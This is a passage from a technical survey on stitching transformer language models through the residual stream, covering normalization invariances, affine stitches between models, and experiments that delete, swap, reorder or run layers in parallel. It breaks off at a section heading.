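# Stitching across Layers and between Language Models through the Residual Stream

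## The residual stream and what compatibility means

Model stitching tests whether two neural networks, or two parts of one network, encode information in compatible forms. An experimenter runs the first part of one network, passes the intermediate result through a simple map, and lets the later part of another network finish the computation. If the output is still good, the two parts were compatible up to that map. In language models, researchers usually make the cut at the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each piece of text and updates at every layer. The residual stream also lets researchers experiment within a single model by skipping, swapping, reordering or repeating layers, often without a map.

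### The stream and its layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses a table called the embedding to look up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head turns each vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

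A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(\mathrm{norm}(x_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the hidden state of one token on entering layer $l$, $f_l$ is whatever the layer computes, and norm is a rescaling step. (This is shorthand. Most models make the update twice per layer, once for attention and once for the MLP, each time with its own normalization, and attention also uses the hidden states of earlier tokens.)

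The hidden state at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the output of another matrix. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The stream's width $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

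At any layer, the hidden states of all the tokens so far determine the next-token prediction. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) proves that, for transformers of this kind, it doesn't matter how those states were produced. An experimenter can therefore cut a model at any layer and insert states from elsewhere.

### Normalization

The norm in the formula is usually one of two operations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the $d$ coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

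$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma} + b$$

The symbol $\mu$ stands for the mean, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, and $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector whose coordinates are all one. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ come out of training, and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. RMSNorm leaves the mean alone and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

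Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm, which omits LayerNorm's mean subtraction, on the hypothesis that this step was unnecessary. They got comparable performance and cut running time by 7 to 64%, depending on the model. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm. LayerNorm is equivalent to subtracting the mean, applying RMSNorm, and adding the bias. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero.

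Normalization changes only the copy of the hidden state that a layer reads. The stream itself stays unnormalized, so its norm can grow from layer to layer.

### Which coordinates are arbitrary

Start with a transformer that has no normalization, and pick any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $S$. Multiply the embedding vectors, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by $S$ on the left. Every hidden state $x$ is now $Sx$. Then multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $S^{-1}$ on the right. A reading matrix $W$ now computes

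$$(W S^{-1})(S x) = W x$$

which is what it computed before. The same goes for the output head, so the new model gives the same scores on every text although its hidden states are different. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, use this argument to show that someone who sees only a model's outputs cannot recover its output head exactly. For stitching, it means that "coordinate 17" has no meaning apart from the weights that read it and write to it.

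Normalization takes away some of this freedom. RMSNorm divides by a quantity proportional to the vector's length, and a general $S$ stretches some vectors more than others. A rotation, which here means any orthogonal matrix $Q$ ($Q^\top Q = I$), including reflections, preserves the length of every vector, so rotating and then dividing gives the same result as dividing and then rotating. The gain multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, so it generally doesn't commute with a rotation, but one can first fold it into the next reading matrix. The remaining normalization then commutes with any rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, call this computational invariance and use it to make models smaller.

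If the gains stay where they are, far fewer changes of coordinates are allowed. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that in an RMSNorm model one may then only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, provided no two coordinates have the same gains throughout. In a LayerNorm model, one may only reorder the coordinates and flip all their signs together. In tests on seven networks, allowed changes altered the output scores by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which isn't allowed because GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, gave an error of 105.8.

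The overall scale is also arbitrary. For any positive $\alpha$, $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, so a model that writes everything at double size behaves the same, up to the small constant under the root. But the factor has to be the same at every depth, because the update formula passes $x_l$ to the next layer with a coefficient of exactly one. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that a scale that varies with depth would need an adjustable multiplier there, which the plain architecture lacks.

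LayerNorm adds another restriction. It subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector that lies along $\mathbf{1}$, so a rotation is harmless only if it leaves $\mathbf{1}$ in place or reverses it. This takes away little freedom. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) counts $\tfrac{1}{2}(d-1)(d-2)$ independent ways to rotate what remains, which is 293,761 for the smallest GPT-2, where $d = 768$. Building the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices removes the restriction, because it turns the model into an RMSNorm model, which can be rotated freely.

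In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained a model of about 200 million parameters using RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates. They then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. This changed the model's loss by far less than the loss varies between training runs with different random seeds.

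However, the same work also found evidence that the axes are not entirely arbitrary. If they were, a strong feature would normally spread over many coordinates, but in a standard model of that size, 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values somewhere in the test text. (The most drastic case is massive activations, which are thousands of times larger than typical values.) Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update of each parameter separately. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why this matters. If you rotate the parameters, train, and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one. So training does seem to favour the axes, but this doesn't imply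 that two training runs put the same thing on the same axis.

### One model and two models

Every layer adds to the same vector, so rotating the stream requires applying the same rotation to the embedding, all the layers and the output head. Van Nierop derives this from the step that carries $x_l$ forward, and *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, makes the same point. Layers of one model therefore share coordinates. If layer 10 writes along some direction, layer 20 can read it along the same direction. Feeding layer 20 the input of layer 10 makes sense as a calculation without any translation, but the result may still be poor because two layers can use the same axes for different content.

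Nothing aligns the axes of two models that started from different random weights, so comparing them requires a map between their coordinates. Sweeney gives the example of two models that compute the same function while coordinate 17 of one is minus coordinate 203 of the other. Models fine-tuned from the same base are an exception, because they begin with the same coordinates and mostly keep them. For separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, he found that reordering coordinates and flipping their signs over the whole stream failed on held-out data, and that only 0.5 to 3.1% of coordinates had stable partners. If such models do encode the same content, the map between them has to mix coordinates.

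### An example in two dimensions

Suppose, ignoring normalization, that two models have streams of width two and both represent two features: $a$, how strongly the text looks French, and $b$, how strongly it looks like a quotation. Model A stores $a$ on its first axis and $b$ on its second, so its hidden state is $(a, b)$. Model B stores $a$ along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $b$ along $(-0.8, 0.6)$.

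Take a text with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. Model A's hidden state is $(3, 1)$. Model B's is

$$3\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(-0.8,\ 0.6) = (1,\ 3)$$

The later layers of B recover each feature by taking the dot product with its direction, which gives $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 3 = 3$ for French and $-0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 3 = 1$ for quotation. Now put A's state $(3, 1)$ into B unchanged. The same dot products give 2.6 and $-1.8$. The quotation feature has the wrong sign, although A had stored it perfectly well. The remedy is a matrix with B's two directions as its columns:

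$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map works for every $a$ and $b$. If B also added a constant vector, say $(5, 0)$, to all its hidden states, the map would have to add that vector too. Compatibility can also hold in only one direction. If B did not store $b$ at all, a matrix could still map A's states to B's by dropping $b$, but no map could recover $b$ from B's states alone.

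### Affine stitches

An affine stitch is this kind of map at full size. Let $h$ be a hidden state of the source model, with width $d_A$, at some chosen layer. The stitch is

$$T(h) = P h + c$$

where $P$ is a matrix with $d_B$ rows and $d_A$ columns, and $c$ is a fixed vector of length $d_B$, the width of the target model. The experimenter runs the source up to the chosen layer, applies $T$ to the hidden state of each token, and runs the target's remaining layers on the result. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, use stitches of this form, which they fit on hidden states of both models for the same text.

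Two residual streams can be compatible even if their widths differ. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that a rectangular matrix with orthonormal columns can move an entire transformer into a wider stream without changing its function. A map into a narrower stream always discards some directions, so whether it works depends on whether those directions carried anything important.

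The idea of stitching comes from *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, in which Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) asked whether different vision networks capture the same information. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) developed it into a general method for comparing networks, again working with vision networks.

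The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and make any two networks look compatible. An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift activations and drop some directions, but it cannot compute a new nonlinear feature or, since it treats each token separately, move information between tokens. Bansal and colleagues still checked their maps by stitching an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The error was high, especially at later layers, so the maps could not make the networks compatible on their own.

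### Prediction, function and exchange

"Compatible" can mean at least three things, and they ask for more and more.

The least demanding is linear prediction: an affine map of the source's hidden states comes close to the target's own hidden states on the same text. The usual measure is explained variance. With $y_i$ for the target's states, $\hat{y}_i$ for the mapped ones and $\bar{y}$ for the average of the $y_i$,

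$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always guessing the average. Perfect prediction would be enough to show compatibility, but real maps leave an error, and $R^2$ counts all errors alike, whether or not the target's later layers are sensitive to them. For example, a stream could have one coordinate with variance 100 and no effect on the output, and another with variance 1 that determines the next token. A map that captures only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but is useless, while one that captures only the second explains 1% and, normalization aside, works perfectly.

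A test of function avoids this by running the target's later layers on the mapped states and scoring their predictions on real text. The score is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 5% scores about 3 nats on it. The model in the rotation test above averaged 3.02. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as the stitched model's loss minus the target's own loss.

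Exchange is stricter still, because the parts must be able to trade places without loss. Between two models, the penalty must be near zero in both directions, and a good score in one direction does not guarantee this. Within one model, a layer must be able to replace another layer, or run at another depth, without changing the output.

For that last condition cross-entropy is too forgiving, because a modified model can get worse on some tokens and better on others. KL divergence compares the new predictions with the old ones directly. If the original model gives token $y$ the probability $p(y)$ and the modified model gives it $q(y)$, then

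$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the modified model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and each token occurs half the time. Both models have the same cross-entropy, 0.71 nats, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08 nats.

The choice of test can change which layer seems most dispensable. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) looked for the most dispensable layer of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Based on centered kernel alignment, a score of how similar two sets of hidden states are, it was layer 7, but removing that layer raised perplexity by 9.6%. Based on swapping pairs of layers and measuring the KL divergence of the output, it was layer 17, and removing that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%.

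## Removing, swapping or replacing a single layer

All the layers of a model read from and write to the same residual stream, so an experimenter can remove a layer, or run it at a different depth, without fitting a map between layers. The simplest experiments remove or move one or two layers of a trained model, keep every weight frozen, and measure how much worse the predictions get.

### The three interventions

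Take two neighbouring layers, $i$ and $i+1$, and call the hidden state that enters the first one $x$. (Here $f$ includes the normalization, to keep the formulas short.) The intact model computes

$$x + f_i(x) + f_{i+1}\big(x + f_i(x)\big)$$

Deleting layer $i$ lets the state pass that position unchanged:

$$x + f_{i+1}(x)$$

Swapping the two runs each of them once, in the opposite order:

$$x + f_{i+1}(x) + f_i\big(x + f_{i+1}(x)\big)$$

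Replacing layer $i$ with layer $i+1$ means copying the weights of layer $i+1$ into position $i$. Layer $i+1$ then runs twice and layer $i$ never runs:

$$x + f_{i+1}(x) + f_{i+1}\big(x + f_{i+1}(x)\big)$$

One can also swap or replace layers that aren't neighbours.

Suppose that two adjacent layers each add nearly the same vector whichever runs first. The intact and swapped models then both compute roughly $x + f_i(x) + f_{i+1}(x)$, so a swap can be harmless even if the two layers do entirely different jobs. Deletion leaves out $f_i(x)$, which harms performance unless the rest of the model makes little use of it. Replacing layer $i$ with a copy of layer $i+1$ gives an error of $f_{i+1}(x) - f_i(x)$, so it is safe if the two layers add similar vectors. If the vectors have equal length and are at right angles, this error is about 1.4 times as long as the deletion error, so deleting a layer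 may do less damage than replacing it with its neighbour.

### Results of deleting and swapping

Researchers first tried deleting layers in image networks. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) found that residual networks, which like transformers add each layer's output to a running total, keep working when one layer is deleted, even if they were not trained to handle this. Convolutional networks without these skip connections do not. The exception was the first layer, on which the residual networks depended heavily. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes these findings and repeats the experiment on transformers, which its authors believed nobody had done before. Again only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer caused a "nearly imperceptible" rise in perplexity.

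Garcia measured this in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, numbered from zero. Deleting layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, layer 15 by 5.4% and layer 13 by 6.5%. These increases equal 0.05 to 0.06 nats of cross-entropy, which could easily be too small to see on a plot that also shows the effect of deleting the first layer.

*Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study. It covers sixteen models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers deleted layers one at a time and swapped neighbouring pairs, running about a million tokens through the model for each layer. Without any fine-tuning, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which considers only the highest-scoring token. Changes to the early and final layers did the most damage, while removing middle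 layers did little.

They also checked what a layer writes after it has moved. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they computed the cosine similarity between the output of each attention part and MLP in the swapped model and outputs in the intact model. A moved part mostly wrote what it would have written in its old position, which is close to the assumption made above. But in roughly the first half of the model, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output resembled that of the MLP it displaced even more than its own usual output. In the second half, the outputs of neighbouring MLPs were close to orthogonal, so these layers seem to be more specialized. Attention became more sensitive to position in the later layers of Pythia, while in GPT-2 it became more redundant.

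Deeper models probably tolerate changes to a single layer better. GPT-2 XL (48 layers) showed smoother trends than Pythia 1.4B (24 layers), which has about the same number of parameters. Lad and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can change its prediction in smaller steps and has more room for redundancy, though they also note that the two families differ in training. Garcia found a similar pattern when replacing layers. The KL divergence for the best pair of layers fell from 0.099 nats in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) to 0.036 in Medium (24) and 0.017 in Large (36), but was 0.020 in XL. These models also get wider as they get deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

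### Four proposed stages

The uneven damage led Lad and colleagues to propose that language models work in four stages.

In the first proposed stage, called detokenization, early layers combine each token with its immediate context, for instance to assemble a word from its pieces. The evidence comes from attention patterns and the damage caused by deleting early layers. Without those layers, later layers receive something close to raw token embeddings.

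In the second stage, feature engineering, layers gradually refine features that represent the text's meaning. Lad and colleagues trained probes, which are linear classifiers on hidden states, to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. In all the models, accuracy rose until about the middle layers and then fell. The overlap between the outputs of neighbouring MLPs also fits this stage, since it suggests that successive layers each do part of the same job.

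The third stage is prediction ensembling, in which many neurons together turn the features into a prediction of the next token. To find these neurons, the experimenters multiplied each MLP neuron's output weights by the output head, which shows how the neuron changes every token's score. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. As they became more common, the "logit lens" prediction, made by applying the output head to a middle layer's hidden state, moved fastest towards the final prediction. In GPT-2 XL, a probe for whether the next token ends in "-ing" did better with a group of these neurons than with any single one, and sometimes better than the model's own top-1 prediction.

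In the last layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons dominate. The MLPs write their largest vectors, and the output distribution generally becomes more concentrated. Lad and colleagues first called this stage residual sharpening and later renamed it residual calibration. Sharpening makes a model more confident, while calibration matches its confidence to its accuracy, which could mean making it less confident. *Calibration Across Layers*, by Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, offers some independent support for the newer name. It found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the later layers of several open models correct the confidence of an answer after the answer itself has settled.

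The four stages are a hypothesis about averages. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow other paths. Much of the evidence consists of curves that bend at similar depths. Deleting a layer can show that the model needs it, but not what the layer does.

### Pruning and the Block Influence score

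If a model hardly needs some of its layers, removing them makes it cheaper to run. That is the aim of layer pruning, and it requires a way to pick the layers. *ShortGPT* (Men and colleagues, 2024) proposed Block Influence, which measures how much a layer turns the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l^\top x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l \rVert \, \lVert x_{l+1} \rVert}\right]$$

ShortGPT scores each layer by one minus the cosine of the angle between its input and output, averaged over tokens. A layer that does not change the state's direction scores zero and is removed first. According to Garcia's survey, ShortGPT removed up to 25% of Llama 2 this way. Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed up to half of the layers of some open models with minimal loss. Because they lightly retrained the models afterwards, their result is better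 evidence of what a shortened model can relearn than of whether the frozen layers were compatible.

Newer methods pay more attention to combinations of layers. EvoPress (2025) runs an evolutionary search over sets of layers, because removing the least damaging layer at each step may not give the least damaging set. BlockPruner (2025) removes attention and MLP blocks separately, and Sliding-Window Merging (2026) merges runs of consecutive layers into one. Combinations matter because deleting layers together can do more damage than the sum of deleting each alone. In GPT-2 Medium, that sum is 0.17 nats for layers 5, 13 and 15, but deleting all three does 0.20 nats of damage.

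### How the test changes the verdict

Garcia's *No Free Swap* compares two of the interventions defined above. For replacement, he copies layer $j$ into position $i$, then does the reverse in a fresh copy of the model, and takes the worse of the two:

$$d_{\mathrm{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{j \leftarrow i})\Big)$$

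For interchange, the two layers trade places:

$$d_{\mathrm{int}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

Here $p$ is the intact model's next-token distribution, and the average runs over a set of prompts. In GPT-2 Medium he tested replacement on all 276 pairs of layers. The closest pairs were nearly all among layers 4 to 8, with distances of about 0.04 nats, while every pair that involved the first or the last layer exceeded 2 nats. The two tests roughly agreed on this model but not on Qwen3-8B. There, layers 25 and 26 had an interchange distance of only 0.056, the lowest of the 102 pairs tested, but a replacement distance of 0.334, and no pair had a replacement distance below 0.17. So some neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B can run in either order even though neither can replace the other.

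He then used each distance to decide which layers to delete. The table gives the rise in perplexity on about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. It includes Block Influence, a random choice of layers, and SLEB, an earlier pruning method that deletes one layer at a time and rescores the remaining layers on sample text after each deletion.

| Layers chosen by | Qwen3-8B: 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | Llama-3.1-8B: 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
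|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 40.3% | 85.0% |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 116.5% | 9.2% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| SLEB | 2.5% | 11.2% | 46.2% | 9.2% | 28.3% | 57.2% |
| Block Influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 259.8% | 24.1% | 489.5% | 764.7% |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | – | 20.2% | 40.4% | 142.1% |

Deleting the layers chosen by interchange degraded Qwen3-8B much less than deleting those chosen by replacement. For three and five layers, the interchange choice was limited to a stretch in the middle of the model. Without that limit, the degradation was 15.3% for three layers and 55.1% for five, still far less than with replacement.

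On Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests performed equally well but selected different layers. Interchange selected layer 25 and replacement selected layer 11, and deleting either one reduced performance by 9.2%. For three layers, interchange selected 24 to 26 and replacement selected 9 to 11. If two different sets are equally dispensable, Llama has no single set of redundant layers. The random choice of three layers did just as well, so neither swap test was useful for choosing three layers to delete from this model.

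Other results also suggest caution. On Pythia-1.4B, deleting five layers chosen by Block Influence led to a smaller rise than deleting five chosen by interchange (187% against 378%), although both ruined the model. Garcia also checked how well the distances track the damage from deletion across many pairs of layers. On Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation was 0.62 for interchange and 0.78 for replacement, though this check also used few prompts. Replacement is the better guide by this measure, yet deleting the layer ranked most dispensable by replacement did more than four times as much damage as deleting the one chosen by interchange. Perhaps replacement works well for identifying the layers a model can't lose but poorly for choosing among the rest. For GPT-2 Medium, Garcia reports a correlation of −0.23 and takes it to mean that deleting close pairs does little damage, but a negative correlation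 means that deleting closer pairs tends to do more damage.

The gap between the tests seems to come from training. Garcia measured two Pythia models at their saved checkpoints and subtracted the interchange distance from the replacement distance for each neighbouring pair of layers. With random weights, the mean difference was about 0.03 nats in both models. By the end of training, it was 0.26 in the model with 410 million parameters and 0.40 in the one with 1.4 billion. The median, however, was lower in the larger model (0.07 against 0.15), so a few very specialized pairs account for its high mean. This growth makes sense because layers with random weights do nothing in particular, while trained layers do different things but often still work in a different order.

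### Why similar states can hide different functions

Block Influence and centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score from the previous section, both compare hidden states. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and when the stream's norm is much larger than that output's, the states before and after the layer will look alike whatever the layer does. High similarity between neighbouring states is therefore largely a consequence of the residual design.

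Suppose a stream has two coordinates and its state at some depth is $(10, 0)$. Layer A adds $(0, 1)$ if the text is a question and $(0, -1)$ if it isn't. For a question, the cosine between $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$ is 0.995, so the Block Influence of A is 0.005 and A looks dispensable. But if a later layer uses the second coordinate to choose between answering the text and continuing it, deleting A removes the information that choice depends on.

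A layer B could do the same thing with the signs reversed, so that the states after B are mirror images of the states after A. CKA ignores rotations and reflections, so it would give the two a perfect score of 1, but replacing A with B would make the model treat every question as a statement.

Layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium are its closest pair by replacement distance. When Garcia merged them into one layer by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677%, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. So even layers that can replace each other in the residual stream may use quite different weights.

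The similarity of hidden states is some guide to which layers a model can do without. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports an experiment that skipped blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The blocks that the model could do without largely matched the groups of layers with similar hidden states, and accuracy collapsed when the skipped block extended across layer 6. Layer 6 also mattered in Garcia's tests, where deleting it alone raised perplexity by 73.9%. The match between dispensable blocks and similar states is a correlation in one model on one benchmark, as the 2026 paper acknowledges.

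### Top-1 accuracy, perplexity and benchmarks

These studies use different measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. If the intact model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 and the modified one gives it 0.35, with all other tokens below 0.3 in both, top-1 accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that token rises by 0.36 nats. The 72 to 95% that Lad and colleagues report therefore can't be converted into perplexity.

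A small rise in average loss can also come with a large drop in ability on some tasks. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B raises perplexity by 2.5%, which is a rise in loss of 0.025 nats. The shortened model kept about 96% of its accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, but only 75% on LAMBADA, where a model has to produce the exact last word of a passage.

Whether the late layers of Qwen3-8B appear redundant depends on the measure. Removing middle layers harms perplexity least. Deleting layers 15, 17 and 20 raises it by 10.2%, while deleting layers 28, 31 and 32 raises it by 48.1%. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that skipping layers harms accuracy on MMLU-Pro up to about layer 25 and is roughly neutral after it. One possible explanation is that the late layers mostly adjust probabilities after earlier layers have determined the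 answer, as Joshi and colleagues observed in other models. Removing them would then raise perplexity on ordinary text but leave most multiple-choice answers unchanged. Testing this would require deleting the same late layers and measuring both perplexity and accuracy.

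## Running layers in another order, in parallel or twice

Deleting or swapping a layer changes one or two steps of the computation. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed a whole span at once. They left the first and last layers of a trained model in place and skipped, copied, reordered or averaged the layers in between. The shortest span was a single layer and the longest was nearly the whole model. (The title compares the layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to the same canvas.)

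Most of the experiments used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, with its weights frozen. The benchmarks were HellaSwag, LAMBADA, ARC (science exam questions), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school maths word problems). Sun and colleagues rescaled each score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the intact model, then took the median across benchmarks. They also tested BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model, but the standard procedure for its benchmarks includes fine-tuning, so BERT could adapt to each change. The Llama2 results are therefore better evidence of what frozen layers tolerate.

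### Six ways to run the middle layers

The table shows the six variants for an imaginary nine-layer model in which layers 4 to 6 form the span. Layers in brackets all receive the same hidden state, and the average of their outputs goes to the next step. The ranking is for Llama2-7B, and 1 means the least damage.

| Variant | Order of execution | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Looped parallel | 1 2 3 (4 5 6) (4 5 6) (4 5 6) 7 8 9 | 1 |
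| Random order | for example 1 2 3 5 4 6 7 8 9 | 2 |
| Reversed order | 1 2 3 6 5 4 7 8 9 | 3 |
| Parallel | 1 2 3 (4 5 6) 7 8 9 | 4 |
| Skipped | 1 2 3 7 8 9 | 5 |
| Centre layer copied | 1 2 3 5 5 5 7 8 9 | 6 |

Llama2-7B got worse gradually as the skipped span grew. When Sun and colleagues plotted scores against the share of layers skipped, the 13B and 70B versions, with 40 and 80 layers, followed much the same curve. Fine-tuning the shortened 7B model on ARC improved its performance if less than 30% of the layers were missing and made it worse beyond that.

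Running the span in the wrong order did less damage than skipping it, so the layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Random orders, averaged over ten draws, did better than the exact reverse. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a random order keeps half of the pairs in the right order on average. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

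These models were all trained with their layers in one fixed order, so their tolerance of reordering is a by-product of ordinary training. LayerShuffle, a method for vision transformers by Freiberger and colleagues (2024), deliberately trains for robustness by randomizing the order of the layers. A network trained this way provides little evidence about whether layers share a format by default, because the training teaches the layers to work in any order.

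### What averaging does to the parallel variants

Sun and colleagues found it curious that the parallel variant did worse than reversing the layers. The arithmetic of averaging may explain part of this. If $x$ is the state that enters a span of $M$ layers, the parallel variant computes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(x + f_i(x)\big) = x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

The average preserves $x$ but divides what each layer writes by $M$, whereas layers run in reverse order write at full strength. In a span of ten layers, each layer contributes a tenth of its usual output, so running a long span in parallel is close to skipping it.

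Looping the parallel span, by feeding the average back into the same layers, makes up for some of the loss. Three passes did much better than one. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of passes from 1 to 28, the best number was roughly proportional to the number of layers in the span, except for the two longest spans, of 29 and 31 layers. One would expect this if looping mainly restores the size lost in averaging, since $M$ passes at a strength of $1/M$ add up to one full pass.

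They tried repeating the layers for a different reason. Some layers might write only when an earlier layer has already written something relevant, as a painter of wheels waits until there is a car on the canvas. A second pass would give such layers the input they lacked in the first. Both explanations could be right. Adding up the layers' outputs in a single pass, instead of averaging them, would help to tell the explanations apart, because it restores the size of the combined output without running any layer twice.

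The parallel variants could also save time. Sun and colleagues estimate that running layers 8 to 24 of Llama2-7B in parallel would cut the time for a pass by about half, given enough memory.

### Which tasks suffer most

Scores on ARC and GSM8K fell fastest under most of the variants, including skipping, reversal and parallel execution. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande fell more slowly. When layers ran in parallel, scores on every benchmark except GSM8K declined gradually. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than "semantic" tasks do.

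One of their examples asks for the total price of three kinds of clothes. The parallel model set up the right calculation but made multiplication errors, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 instead of 49.50 and 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126.

The evidence that order in particular matters is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because skipping layers also lowered scores most on ARC and GSM8K, even though the remaining layers still ran in their original order. GSM8K is also less forgiving than HellaSwag. On GSM8K a model has to write out several steps, and one wrong number makes the answer wrong, while on HellaSwag it only has to rank a few possible endings. Damage of any kind would probably show up first on GSM8K.

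### Early, middle and final layers

Sun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of layers, averaged over the benchmarks, to see where the tolerant region begins and ends. In Llama2-13B, the layers fall into four groups by similarity: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long run of middle layers, and the last one or two layers. Llama2-7B and Pythia models from 70 million parameters upwards have a similar pattern, and in each Pythia model the final group is a single layer.

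High similarity could have trivial causes, as the previous section explained. In a later experiment on another model, Ng (2026) points out in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* that a large component common to all hidden states at a given layer dominates the raw cosine. Sun and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that the boundaries in the matrix for Llama2-7B match the places where skipping or switching layers starts to do serious damage. They take the similarity and this match together as evidence that the middle layers use a common representation space.

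Copying the centre layer over its neighbours did more harm than any other variant, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. The middle layers are therefore not interchangeable, and they appear to do different jobs in a common space.

### Why copies of the centre layer do more harm than a gap

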